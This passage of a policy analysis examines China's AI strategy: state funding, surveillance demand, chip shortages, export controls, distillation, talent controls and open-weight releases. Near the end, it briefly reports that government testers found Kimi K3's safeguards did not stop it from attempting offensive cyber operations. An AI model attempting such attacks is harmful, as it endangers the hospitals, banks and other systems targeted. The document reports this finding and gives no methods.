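The plan is less focused on the AI frontier than press coverage made it sound. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The examples listed with that pledge in the plan's text are integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list does not include AI models, although they depend on two of the listed items, chips and basic software.

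The plan's practical support could still help frontier developers. It calls for feasibility studies of extremely large computing clusters, government purchases of computing services and a larger tax deduction for research spending. Chinese banks began lending more to technology companies in the same month, and some aimed for growth of around 30%, according to Paul Triolo's contribution to the forum. Loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025.

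### Political stability as a source of demand

The party also buys AI because it wants to stay in power. The 2017 plan described AI as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability, partly because it could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". The AI+ document also promotes using AI for public security early warning.

Police demand for facial recognition has helped companies build commercial products. The best evidence is *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022). A company that analyses police video gains access to far more images of faces than it could collect itself. It may then be able to use the data, or an algorithm trained on it, in a product for shops.

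In a simplified form of the economists' model, a company's output of commercial software depends on government data, private data, tools that serve both government and commercial customers, and the staff and equipment reserved for commercial work. More government data raises this output directly and may lead the company to build better tools. But police work can also take engineers away from commercial products, so the overall effect on output could be positive or negative.

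Beraja and colleagues linked nearly all of China's facial-recognition companies to their government contracts. They used a neural network to sort each company's products, taken from official software registrations, into commercial and government software. They then counted the high-resolution surveillance cameras that authorities in each prefecture, an administrative area below a province, had already bought. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the prefecture had more cameras than the median and "data-scarce" if it had fewer.

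Every company in the study had won a police contract. Any contract can bring money, prestige and political connections, so those benefits alone should not produce a difference between companies with data-rich contracts and those with data-scarce ones. The companies with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years. They also released more software for government, so the extra commercial work did not come at the expense of police work.

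The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes a causal effect more credible. The economists tested whether better access to capital, different tasks, reputation, new markets or local connections could explain the result, and concluded that these factors could not. But they could not fully rule out that companies about to improve for some unobserved reason were more likely to win contracts in places with many cameras. Product counts do not measure quality, and the economists inferred access to data from the number of cameras.

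This result does not apply directly to frontier language models, which learn mainly from text and code. Video of pedestrians is of little use for training a chatbot. SenseTime and Megvii, the former leaders in facial recognition, are not among the eight leading developers of large general models. Surveillance demand may have drawn talent towards a technology that turned out to be peripheral to frontier AI. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned in *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, an earlier version of the study, that such demand could promote growth while distorting innovation and crowding out other work.

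Health care may offer a closer parallel today. One company told Graylin and colleagues that it had free access to data covering about 300 million patients a year, including complete records and more than 4,000 types of test. Such access could give Chinese companies an advantage in medical AI, though this is again a specialised field.

### Growth, jobs and the party's legitimacy

The party's need for economic growth probably creates more demand for AI than policing does. The party does not face competitive elections, and part of its claim to govern rests on rising living standards. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) argues that the spread of AI through the economy supports the party's legitimacy. With the property sector in trouble and the economy weak, leaders have few other industries that could plausibly grow as fast.

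In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, who heads China's planning agency, publicly cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. This matches the target for related industries that the State Council set in 2017. Because the government has repeated the figure, it would find it awkward to announce a long pause in AI development.

But legitimacy also depends on jobs. The Five-Year Plan mentions AI's effect on employment several times, with promises to monitor the labour market, retrain workers and help companies keep staff. The government is also preparing a policy on AI and employment. If AI agents began replacing office workers in large numbers, the concern for stability that now favours AI adoption could lead the government to slow it, though not necessarily to slow the training of stronger models.

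### The state as a venture capitalist

Much of China's public money for AI goes through government venture capital funds. A government agency usually manages each fund and can veto its investments, while state-owned companies and banks put in much of the remaining money. Many of these funds invest in other funds, which makes it hard to see which companies ultimately receive the money.

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Beraja, Peng and colleagues traced these investments through up to four layers of ownership. They found 1,863 government funds with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. Between 2000 and 2023, the funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies. AI received 23% of government funds' investment and 21% of private funds' investment, so the state favoured AI only slightly more than private investors did.

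Private funds concentrated on rich coastal regions, while government funds spread their investments more evenly across the country. At the time of investment, the companies private funds chose had typically produced three times as much software as those government funds chose. The state-backed companies then grew faster, increasing their software output by about 500% by the end of 2023. But they had started from a lower base, and the privately backed companies still produced more in total.

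Government money may also attract private money. Of the AI companies that received both, 71% got their first government investment before their first private one. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when it had invested through another fund. Beraja and colleagues interpret direct investment as a signal that officials approve of a company, which is valuable to private investors where a change of policy can ruin an industry.

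That explanation is plausible, but the study describes a pattern without proving its cause. Government funds might invest earlier, or private investors might be buying political connections. The data come partly from public announcements, which favour successful deals. The economists also say it is unclear whether the returns justify the cost.

For frontier AI, the larger problem is that the money was spread thinly. The $184 billion averaged about $19 million per company over more than two decades. The study also defined AI broadly. It found 1.4 million AI companies by searching business registrations for terms such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". Most have nothing to do with training large general models.

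The number of new government funds also fell, from an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018 to 115 a year from 2019 onward. The study's data end in 2023, so they don't cover the investment that followed DeepSeek's success.

### State stakes, computing power and private money

The state now owns part of several frontier developers, but its stakes are a poor guide to how much it funds. DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in June 2026, yet the national AI fund holds well under 1% of the company.

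Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as "partially state-owned", which is accurate but could mislead. More importantly, they observe that DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on an expectation of long-term state support. This expectation can speed up development without any public spending, because investors will tolerate years of losses if they think Beijing would not let a national champion fail.

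Central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, but companies that plan to expand abroad often resist state investment because foreign customers and regulators may distrust a state-owned supplier. The need for foreign sales therefore limits how much of the sector the state can buy.

Public investment is easier to see in computing infrastructure. A national project launched in 2022 is moving data centres towards western provinces with cheap land and electricity. By mid-2024 the state had directly invested more than $6.1 billion in eight national computing clusters, which had attracted another $28 billion, according to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025). Yu notes that China also has twice the energy capacity of the United States. Frontier developers can benefit from this infrastructure and energy, but so can other users, such as a city government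 running a traffic system. The projects also cannot supply the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack.

China's large private internet companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets in the 2017 plan (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*).

Private investors can also withdraw. Venture funding for AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025, even though DeepSeek had just drawn worldwide attention. State-owned companies and local governments, some of them deeply in debt, took the lead instead, but they mainly launched projects to use DeepSeek's models. These projects did not replace the lost investment in building new models.

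The fall kept money from the strongest companies only briefly. In 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares and DeepSeek held a funding round. But Chinese technology companies have only a fraction of their American rivals' resources, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium said on the Trivium China Podcast in July.

### Racing to human-level AI, or spreading what exists

The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, makes the most detailed case that China's government is pursuing AGI. It notes that the 2017 plan already included theories of general AI among its research subjects. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute devoted to general AI. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI", a phrase close to the wording that entered the national plan in 2026.

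Other provinces followed. Anhui adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a national competition with more than 300 teams, whose winners could receive provincial subsidies if they moved to Anhui. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. This can be read as treating the spread of AI and frontier research as parts of the same strategy, in which adoption funds the research that frees China from foreign suppliers.

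These examples show that officials like the phrase "general AI", but they give less evidence of what officials are paying for. Anhui's event was a competition for applications, which a team could enter without trying to build human-level AI. The think tank also treats the AI+ targets for smart devices and agents as a kind of AGI benchmark, but an agent that books hospital appointments would count towards those targets.

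The newsletter analysis *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* concludes more cautiously that the plan focuses on productive uses of AI in the near term and supports several technical approaches besides ever-larger models. Costigan likewise thinks officials have steered companies towards current uses of AI and away from focusing solely on AGI. This interpretation better fits the numerical targets, which local officials have to meet.

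Some developers' stated goals are much more ambitious than those in the government's documents. Liang Wenfeng has said publicly that he wants DeepSeek to create AGI. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and named artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as the ultimate goal. Wu was also promoting Alibaba's products, and a company can profit from such ambitions whether or not it achieves them. Still, a secret state programme isn't needed to explain why Chinese companies are trying to build very capable models.

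Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several, according to Graylin and colleagues. A system that could do most human work could also do most of the work of an AI researcher or a hacker, and it would be just as hard to control as the superintelligence discussed in Silicon Valley, even though the goal sounds more modest. The dispute over translating *tongyong rengong zhineng* therefore matters less for safety than it might seem, because a company trying to make AI useful for every job could build much the same system.

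The Five-Year Plan supports the view that private companies lead. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, thinks it reflects a long-standing worry that too many Chinese discoveries happen in state universities and too few in companies. In response, the planners promised leading companies more say over technical approaches, partners and spending in state-funded projects. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, argues that the state makes it profitable for companies to follow its priorities rather than directing them to build specific models.

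Foreign customers may do more than officials to push developers towards stronger models. Chinese users pay little for AI services other than video generation, and sales abroad have become the main source of growth. A customer in Brazil or Germany can easily compare Moonshot's Kimi with an American model, so Moonshot has to keep improving it. By contrast, a local government under pressure to report progress on AI+ may be satisfied with last year's model.

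Wider adoption could still help advance frontier AI by giving developers revenue and information about where their models fail. Open weights reduce this benefit because a hospital or province can download DeepSeek's model and adapt it without paying DeepSeek, for far less than it would cost to train its own. When the developer hosts the service, serving each new user takes computing power that could go to training. The government's push for adoption could therefore slightly delay the next model while chips are scarce.

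Adoption could also make it harder for regulators to withdraw a model with a dangerous fault later, if hospitals, factories and government offices all came to depend on a few general models. Regulators would have the legal authority to act, but local officials who had reported the model's use as an achievement would have a reason to argue for keeping it.

### Curbing waste and destructive competition

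Central officials also have to limit the waste that their own targets encourage. Local governments rushed to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or the grid could power them. In response, the Five-Year Plan calls for "orderly" construction and a national network that sends computing work to underused centres. Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum that this gives planners more control over where new capacity goes.

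The plan also encourages organisations to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of running their own servers. A state-backed think tank puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Thousands of small installations compete for the limited supply of AI chips and use them less efficiently than Alibaba or Huawei could.

Beijing has done less about price wars among AI developers. It is testing its list of prohibited practices for online platforms in markets other than AI models. Graylin and colleagues report that officials seemed willing to make Chinese companies compete less aggressively abroad, where their methods have alarmed other countries. Robot makers at the Shanghai conference spoke openly of "involution", the Chinese term for competition so fierce that nobody gains. More than 200 robotics companies exhibited, and participants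 expected many to merge or fail within two years.

The market has already reduced the number of model developers. More than 100 models were shown at the 2025 conference, but far fewer in 2026. Fewer competitors and fewer badly planned data centres would slow AI projects in some provinces, but not necessarily frontier development. If planners succeed in moving chips and customers to the large cloud companies, the developers closest to the frontier could get more computing power.

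## Domestic chips and limited computing power

Chinese AI developers are short of chips for two reasons. The United States restricts which chips they can buy, and Beijing discourages them from buying some of the American chips that Washington still allows. Beijing does this to build up Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Until those chipmakers catch up, the policy leaves AI developers with less computing power than they could have.

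### Two governments, one shortage

Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, though not consistently, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H200, an older chip still useful for training, to approved Chinese customers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. By May 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but still barred sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

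Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia became public in 2025. That July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules. In September, it reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Even the H20 was more advanced than the chips Chinese companies could produce, according to Fortune (2025).

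Beijing then limited imports of the H200 too. In July 2026 officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. For inference (running a finished model), officials wanted them to use Chinese chips first. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

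For much of 2026, Washington allowed H200 sales and Beijing held most of the chips back. The stockpile in Hong Kong gives a rough idea of how much computing power Chinese firms went without. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that its best chip has half the performance of an H100. The chips in Hong Kong therefore have about four-fifths as much computing power as everything Huawei will produce this year.

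In November, American restrictions again became the main obstacle. Nvidia said on November 17 that it would stop selling H200s in China, although it held some export licences. Two days later, a new American rule made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Jensen Huang, who had long lobbied for sales to China, returned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 23. But Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) found in *Jensen Huang is back* that analysts expected little relief. Beijing could still release the chips in Hong Kong, but Nvidia no longer plans to send more.

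The two policies also reinforce each other, because each American restriction gives Chinese officials a better argument for avoiding American suppliers. ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang Defends Nvidia Links and China Chip Policies Before Congress* (2026) reports that Huang told Congress in December that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market to grow in. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, but Beijing's import limits show that Chinese officials do want such a market.

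### How large the gap is

According to leaked minutes cited by Cheung and Wang, Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and needed four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. This is the best-known estimate, but Liang has not confirmed the minutes.

Independent figures support the four-to-one ratio as a rough average. Somala and Bye estimate that two of Huawei's best chips match one Nvidia H100, and seven match one B300, a current Nvidia chip. They also estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

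That is close to Liang's 5%, but it compares two manufacturers rather than two countries. Chinese companies also use imported, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies would have access to the equivalent of about one million H100s in overseas data centres by the end of 2026. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power. Together these figures imply a total equivalent to about 3.3 million H100s. If that were 5% of the American total, the United States would have the equivalent of 66 million, more than three times Nvidia's entire 2026 output. Liang's figure is therefore probably too low for all the computing power Chinese companies can use, though it is about right for what China can make.

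American companies also spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Cheung and Wang, citing the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, put AI spending in 2025 at $350 billion or more for America's four largest technology companies and at less than $40 billion for their Chinese rivals combined. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. That would be nearly half of the Chinese total, which seems plausible for one of the country's largest investors in AI. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. The American figure is rising fast. Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026) cites a projection by the investment bank Jefferies of about $695 billion for 2026, although this covers all capital spending, not only AI.

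Chan blames the shortage of computing power on both export controls and limited capital. But Chinese companies can spend heavily when they are allowed to buy chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules permit. The combined list price was above $35 billion, nearly as much as estimated Chinese AI spending for all of 2025. Start-ups have less money, and they divide scarce chips among many similar projects. In a transcript published by The Low Down (2026), Liang complained that China had far too many companies building basic models, while the United States had about three.

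Chinese developers also lack high-quality labelled training data. Liang has blamed the lag mainly on computing power, but in the same transcript he said that the bottleneck for this data was time, and that more money or chips would not speed up the work. A sudden supply of Nvidia chips would therefore not close the gap immediately.

### DeepSeek's attempts to use Huawei chips

DeepSeek shows how pressure to use domestic chips can slow a leading developer. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of its R1 model that January. It also reported that failed training runs had delayed R1's successor, which was planned for May. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026) lists the reported problems as unstable performance, slow connections between chips, and limitations in Huawei's software.

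These faults matter most in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Thousands of chips have to work in step and constantly exchange results, so one chip's crash or slow connection can hold up all the others. Inference is easier because a much smaller group of chips can answer each user. Post-training, which refines the model afterwards, usually needs less computing power than pre-training. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips have done well at inference but struggled with training.

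DeepSeek released V4, its next major generation, in spring 2026, more than a year after R1, with smaller upgrades in between. The account of failed training on Ascend chips depends on unnamed sources, and chips may not explain the whole delay. Liang told investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which suggests that data was also slowing the company.

Later evidence shows progress, but some of the claims come from organisations with a reason to promote Chinese chips.

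| Claim | Source | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Ascend 910C chips carried out the full post-training of a V4 model | Shenzhen's government, June 2026 | A Huawei-led team did the work, and it did not include pre-training |
| Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips | Leaked minutes of the investor meeting | Whether DeepSeek has received them all |
| Huawei would deliver training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026 | Two people's account of what Liang told investors | Whether deliveries have begun |
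| DeepSeek's programming tools support Ascend chips | DeepSeek's own software release, September 30, 2026 | Which chips trained its models |

*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports the claim from Shenzhen, and The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports the expected deliveries. None of this shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips. Software support makes it easier to run DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips, but does not show how much of the company's own service runs on them.

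The 16,000 chips would have about the computing power of 8,000 H100s. Somala and Bye say training a frontier model now takes tens of thousands of AI chips. According to *The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's analysis of the minutes, Liang said bigger companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support the domestic industry. If the minutes are accurate, a leading developer is spending part of its budget on a national goal rather than on the chips it would prefer.

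Another developer, Zhipu, has got further with Huawei's hardware. It trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips, according to Graylin and colleagues. But they found that training frontier models still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips in other countries. They also note that adapting models to domestic chips takes engineering time. A company that uses both Nvidia and Huawei chips has to maintain two versions of its software, which takes engineers away from work on the next model.

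### When self-reliance might pay off

Self-reliance could eventually speed up Chinese AI by ending Washington's ability to cut off supplies. Developers' problems with today's chips also help Huawei improve the next ones. DeepSeek is working with Huawei to design future chips, according to two people quoted in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028.

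China's AI industry could rely on Huawei without Huawei catching up with Nvidia. Liang suggested that Huawei could free the industry from Nvidia within a year, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026), but Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia in both performance and production until 2030.

Their main reason is manufacturing. Huawei's chips come from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot fit as many transistors into the same space as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The United States restricts sales of the machines SMIC would need, and Somala and Bye expect China to produce its own only after 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by making larger chips and connecting up to 8,192 of them into one system. It also plans to stack layers of circuitry, but its AI chips will not use this until 2030, two years after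 Nvidia's are expected to.

For now, pressure to buy Chinese chips can do little to increase supply. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. When the factories are full, an extra order from DeepSeek mainly takes chips from another Chinese company. Turning away an imported H200 reduces the country's total supply.

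### How companies get by

Companies have responded first by making their models more efficient. A common design, called mixture of experts, divides a model into many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each word. TechNews reports that Liang told investors DeepSeek's computing power could support only models on the order of ten billion parameters, yet the V4 model in Shenzhen's announcement has 1.6 trillion. He was probably counting only the parameters a model uses for each word.

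Because chips are scarce, Chinese developers have a strong reason to use computing power efficiently. Liang said that American companies had not developed the same skill because they did not need it. But efficiency alone cannot close the gap, because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods and American companies can apply them to far more chips. Publishing model weights also helps Chinese developers, since chipmakers and outside developers can then improve the software for free.

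Renting computers abroad has been more valuable. A chip in Malaysia needs no Chinese import approval, so a company that rents one can avoid Beijing's limits as well as the old American ones. Nvidia began restricting this business before the new rule. In early November it told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

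The November rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to such a centre. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or only about 750 H100s. The rule combines the capacity of linked centres, so a provider cannot easily avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites. Centres that already serve Chinese customers above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

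The effects appeared within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said a future Hunyuan model could take longer to develop and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's Wu Yongming said the company might scale back its data centre plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. A Maybank analyst expects Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they may have to rent computing power from larger rivals.

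Some companies also use smuggled chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). Black-market prices suggest that demand far exceeds supply. By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

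### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, reduces the need for computing power and labelled data. A developer can quickly pick up what the stronger model's developer learned through expensive experiments.

American complaints about distillation have grown. In April 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission noted that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu had all faced accusations of large-scale distillation. On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

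Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is indeed common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing products.

Washington and the Chinese industry also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek's researchers expected the loss of distillation to add only a few months to their lag, which supports the second view, but they have a reason to play down what they owe to American models.

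Beijing pursues self-reliance selectively. The commission observed that Chinese leaders had put much less pressure on companies over distilling American models than over using foreign hardware. Dependence on distillation may be easier to tolerate because developers keep the models they have already trained if Washington cuts off access, though they would find it harder to build the next version.

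### What the shortage means for safety

The chip shortage probably slows Chinese frontier AI more than any of Beijing's content rules do. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a CNBC report that limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027. A wider gap could give American companies more time to examine their own models before a Chinese rival catches up.

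Limited computing power also affects the internal use of models, which China's filing rules do not cover. Liang told investors that DeepSeek wanted each new model to help its staff build the next one, even before it was useful to customers. With fewer chips, a company can run fewer copies of its model as research assistants, so this cycle should move more slowly.

But a shortage does not make a company use the extra time to look for dangerous faults. Several Chinese contacts, who also want Washington to sell China more chips, told Graylin and colleagues that American restrictions made safety worse because companies with little computing power were more likely to skimp on testing. A shortage doesn't justify skipping basic tests before a release, since they take much less computing power than training a model. It better explains why companies would neglect large safety experiments, such as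 training several versions of a model to see how a dangerous behaviour develops.

Graylin and colleagues also found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own. Such laboratories would probably use most of any additional chips for training and customers. A good test would compare the share of computing power that companies gave to safety work before and after they lost access to chips, but the companies do not publish those figures.

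The shortage can also make companies more eager to catch up. According to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026), Huawei's Eric Xu argued in September 2026 that Chinese laboratories should build faster because they could not yet see the risks that American ones were reporting. Xu is right that a company may need a very capable model to study some dangers directly. But a laboratory that waits until a danger appears in its own model has less time to prepare. Huawei would also sell more chips if its customers followed Xu's advice.

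Beijing's limits on the H200 show that it will accept slower progress for a goal it values enough, in this case independence from American suppliers. It kept useful chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek while they were trying to catch up with American rivals. But officials still offered to let in some H200s for training, the work for which Chinese chips were least suitable.

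## Controls on staff, capital and models leaving China

Beijing restricts what leaves China's AI industry as well as the foreign chips that come in. Since 2025 it has tried to stop researchers, start-ups and know-how from passing to the United States, and in October 2026 it extended these efforts to AI models. Some of the measures are published government decisions, while others have been reported only by news outlets citing unnamed people.

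### Staff and money

The best-documented case is Manus, an AI agent that drew wide attention after its Chinese developers launched it in spring 2025. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) describes what followed. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries opened an investigation. In April 2026 the NDRC's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and become independent again.

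Beijing therefore still had power over the company after it moved to Singapore. But the reversal came eight months after the sale was announced, and Meta's engineers keep anything they learned in the meantime. The decision probably matters more as a warning to other founders. State Council rules on outbound investment, in force since July 1, 2026, give officials a more regular way to control where AI companies move their people and shares.

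The evidence for restrictions on individual researchers is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they might reveal secrets. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and describe their meetings afterwards. In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, was holding the passports of some DeepSeek staff. It also reported that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors before they could meet the company's managers.

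In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had discussed new limits on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. *The Silicon Curtain*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter commentary on that report, notes that the officials also considered making it a national security offence to leak or steal proprietary AI technology.

| Measure | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Block on Meta's purchase of Manus | Official decision and a statement by Manus | Strong |
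| Outbound investment rules | Published State Council rules | Strong |
| Advice to avoid travel to the United States | News report with unnamed sources | Moderate; unclear how many people it covered |
| Passports held at DeepSeek | News report with unnamed sources | Moderate; unclear whether officials ordered it |
| Screening of DeepSeek's investors | News report with unnamed sources | Moderate; unclear whether it continued |
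| Limits on who may fund start-ups | News report on private talks | Weak as evidence of policy, since officials were only discussing it |

None of these measures directly limits the training of a stronger model. Keeping engineers in China may even help Chinese developers, because American companies cannot hire the engineers away as easily. But researchers who cannot travel lose informal contact with foreign colleagues, including those who study AI safety. The threat to start-ups is mainly financial, because founders and investors lose the chance to sell to a rich American buyer.

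Limits on foreign funding would probably do little harm to the strongest developers. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). A young company without such backers would have fewer alternatives to foreign funding.

### Why Beijing has allowed open weights

The Chinese government is protective of its engineers but lets companies give away their best models, which seems odd. Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and called it the largest open-weight system yet built. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

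A shortage of computing power partly explains why Chinese companies release their models' weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that companies short of chips struggle to serve users while training their next model. A foreign company that downloads the weights and runs the model itself uses its own chips.

Open weights also give China influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body through which China promises developing countries access to AI. Developers have built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Singapore's national AI programme has also used Qwen. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries adopting Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance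 norms that come with them. That may be optimistic, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model to suit local rules, as Singapore can do without accepting Beijing's politics.

The third motive is offline use by Chinese ministries, banks and the armed forces. Even a domestic developer could cut off their access to a closed model. With the weights, they can run a model on their own computers and train it further on classified data. This is a good reason for the state to want the weights but a weaker reason to let everyone have them, since DeepSeek could deliver a model to a ministry without publishing it.

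Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV, argues for openness on safety grounds in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing it takes far fewer, so publishing the weights lets many more laboratories and government departments look for faults. The argument is sound as far as testing goes, but if testers find a serious fault, the developer cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

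In a July speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided exactly how to balance the two.

Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk. That inference assumes officials had assessed the risk, but no rule required them to examine the weights before publication, and they may not have looked closely.

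### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop open releases. Running the strongest models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone using one to organise protests would still have to reach people through heavily monitored platforms.

A cyber threat is more plausible. US and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, although its abilities were well behind those of the best American models. A more capable open model could help criminals attack Chinese hospitals or banks, and Beijing would be embarrassed if a Chinese model caused a disaster abroad. Webster points out that an attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive. The most dangerous state attackers already have other tools, so a stronger open model might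 change the threat to China less than one would expect from its test scores.

A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also alarm the leadership. Officials could still ask developers to remove dangerous information from the training data, or to train the model to refuse requests for it, rather than ban open releases. Beijing would give up less that way, but these measures are less reliable for open-weight models because users can retrain the models.

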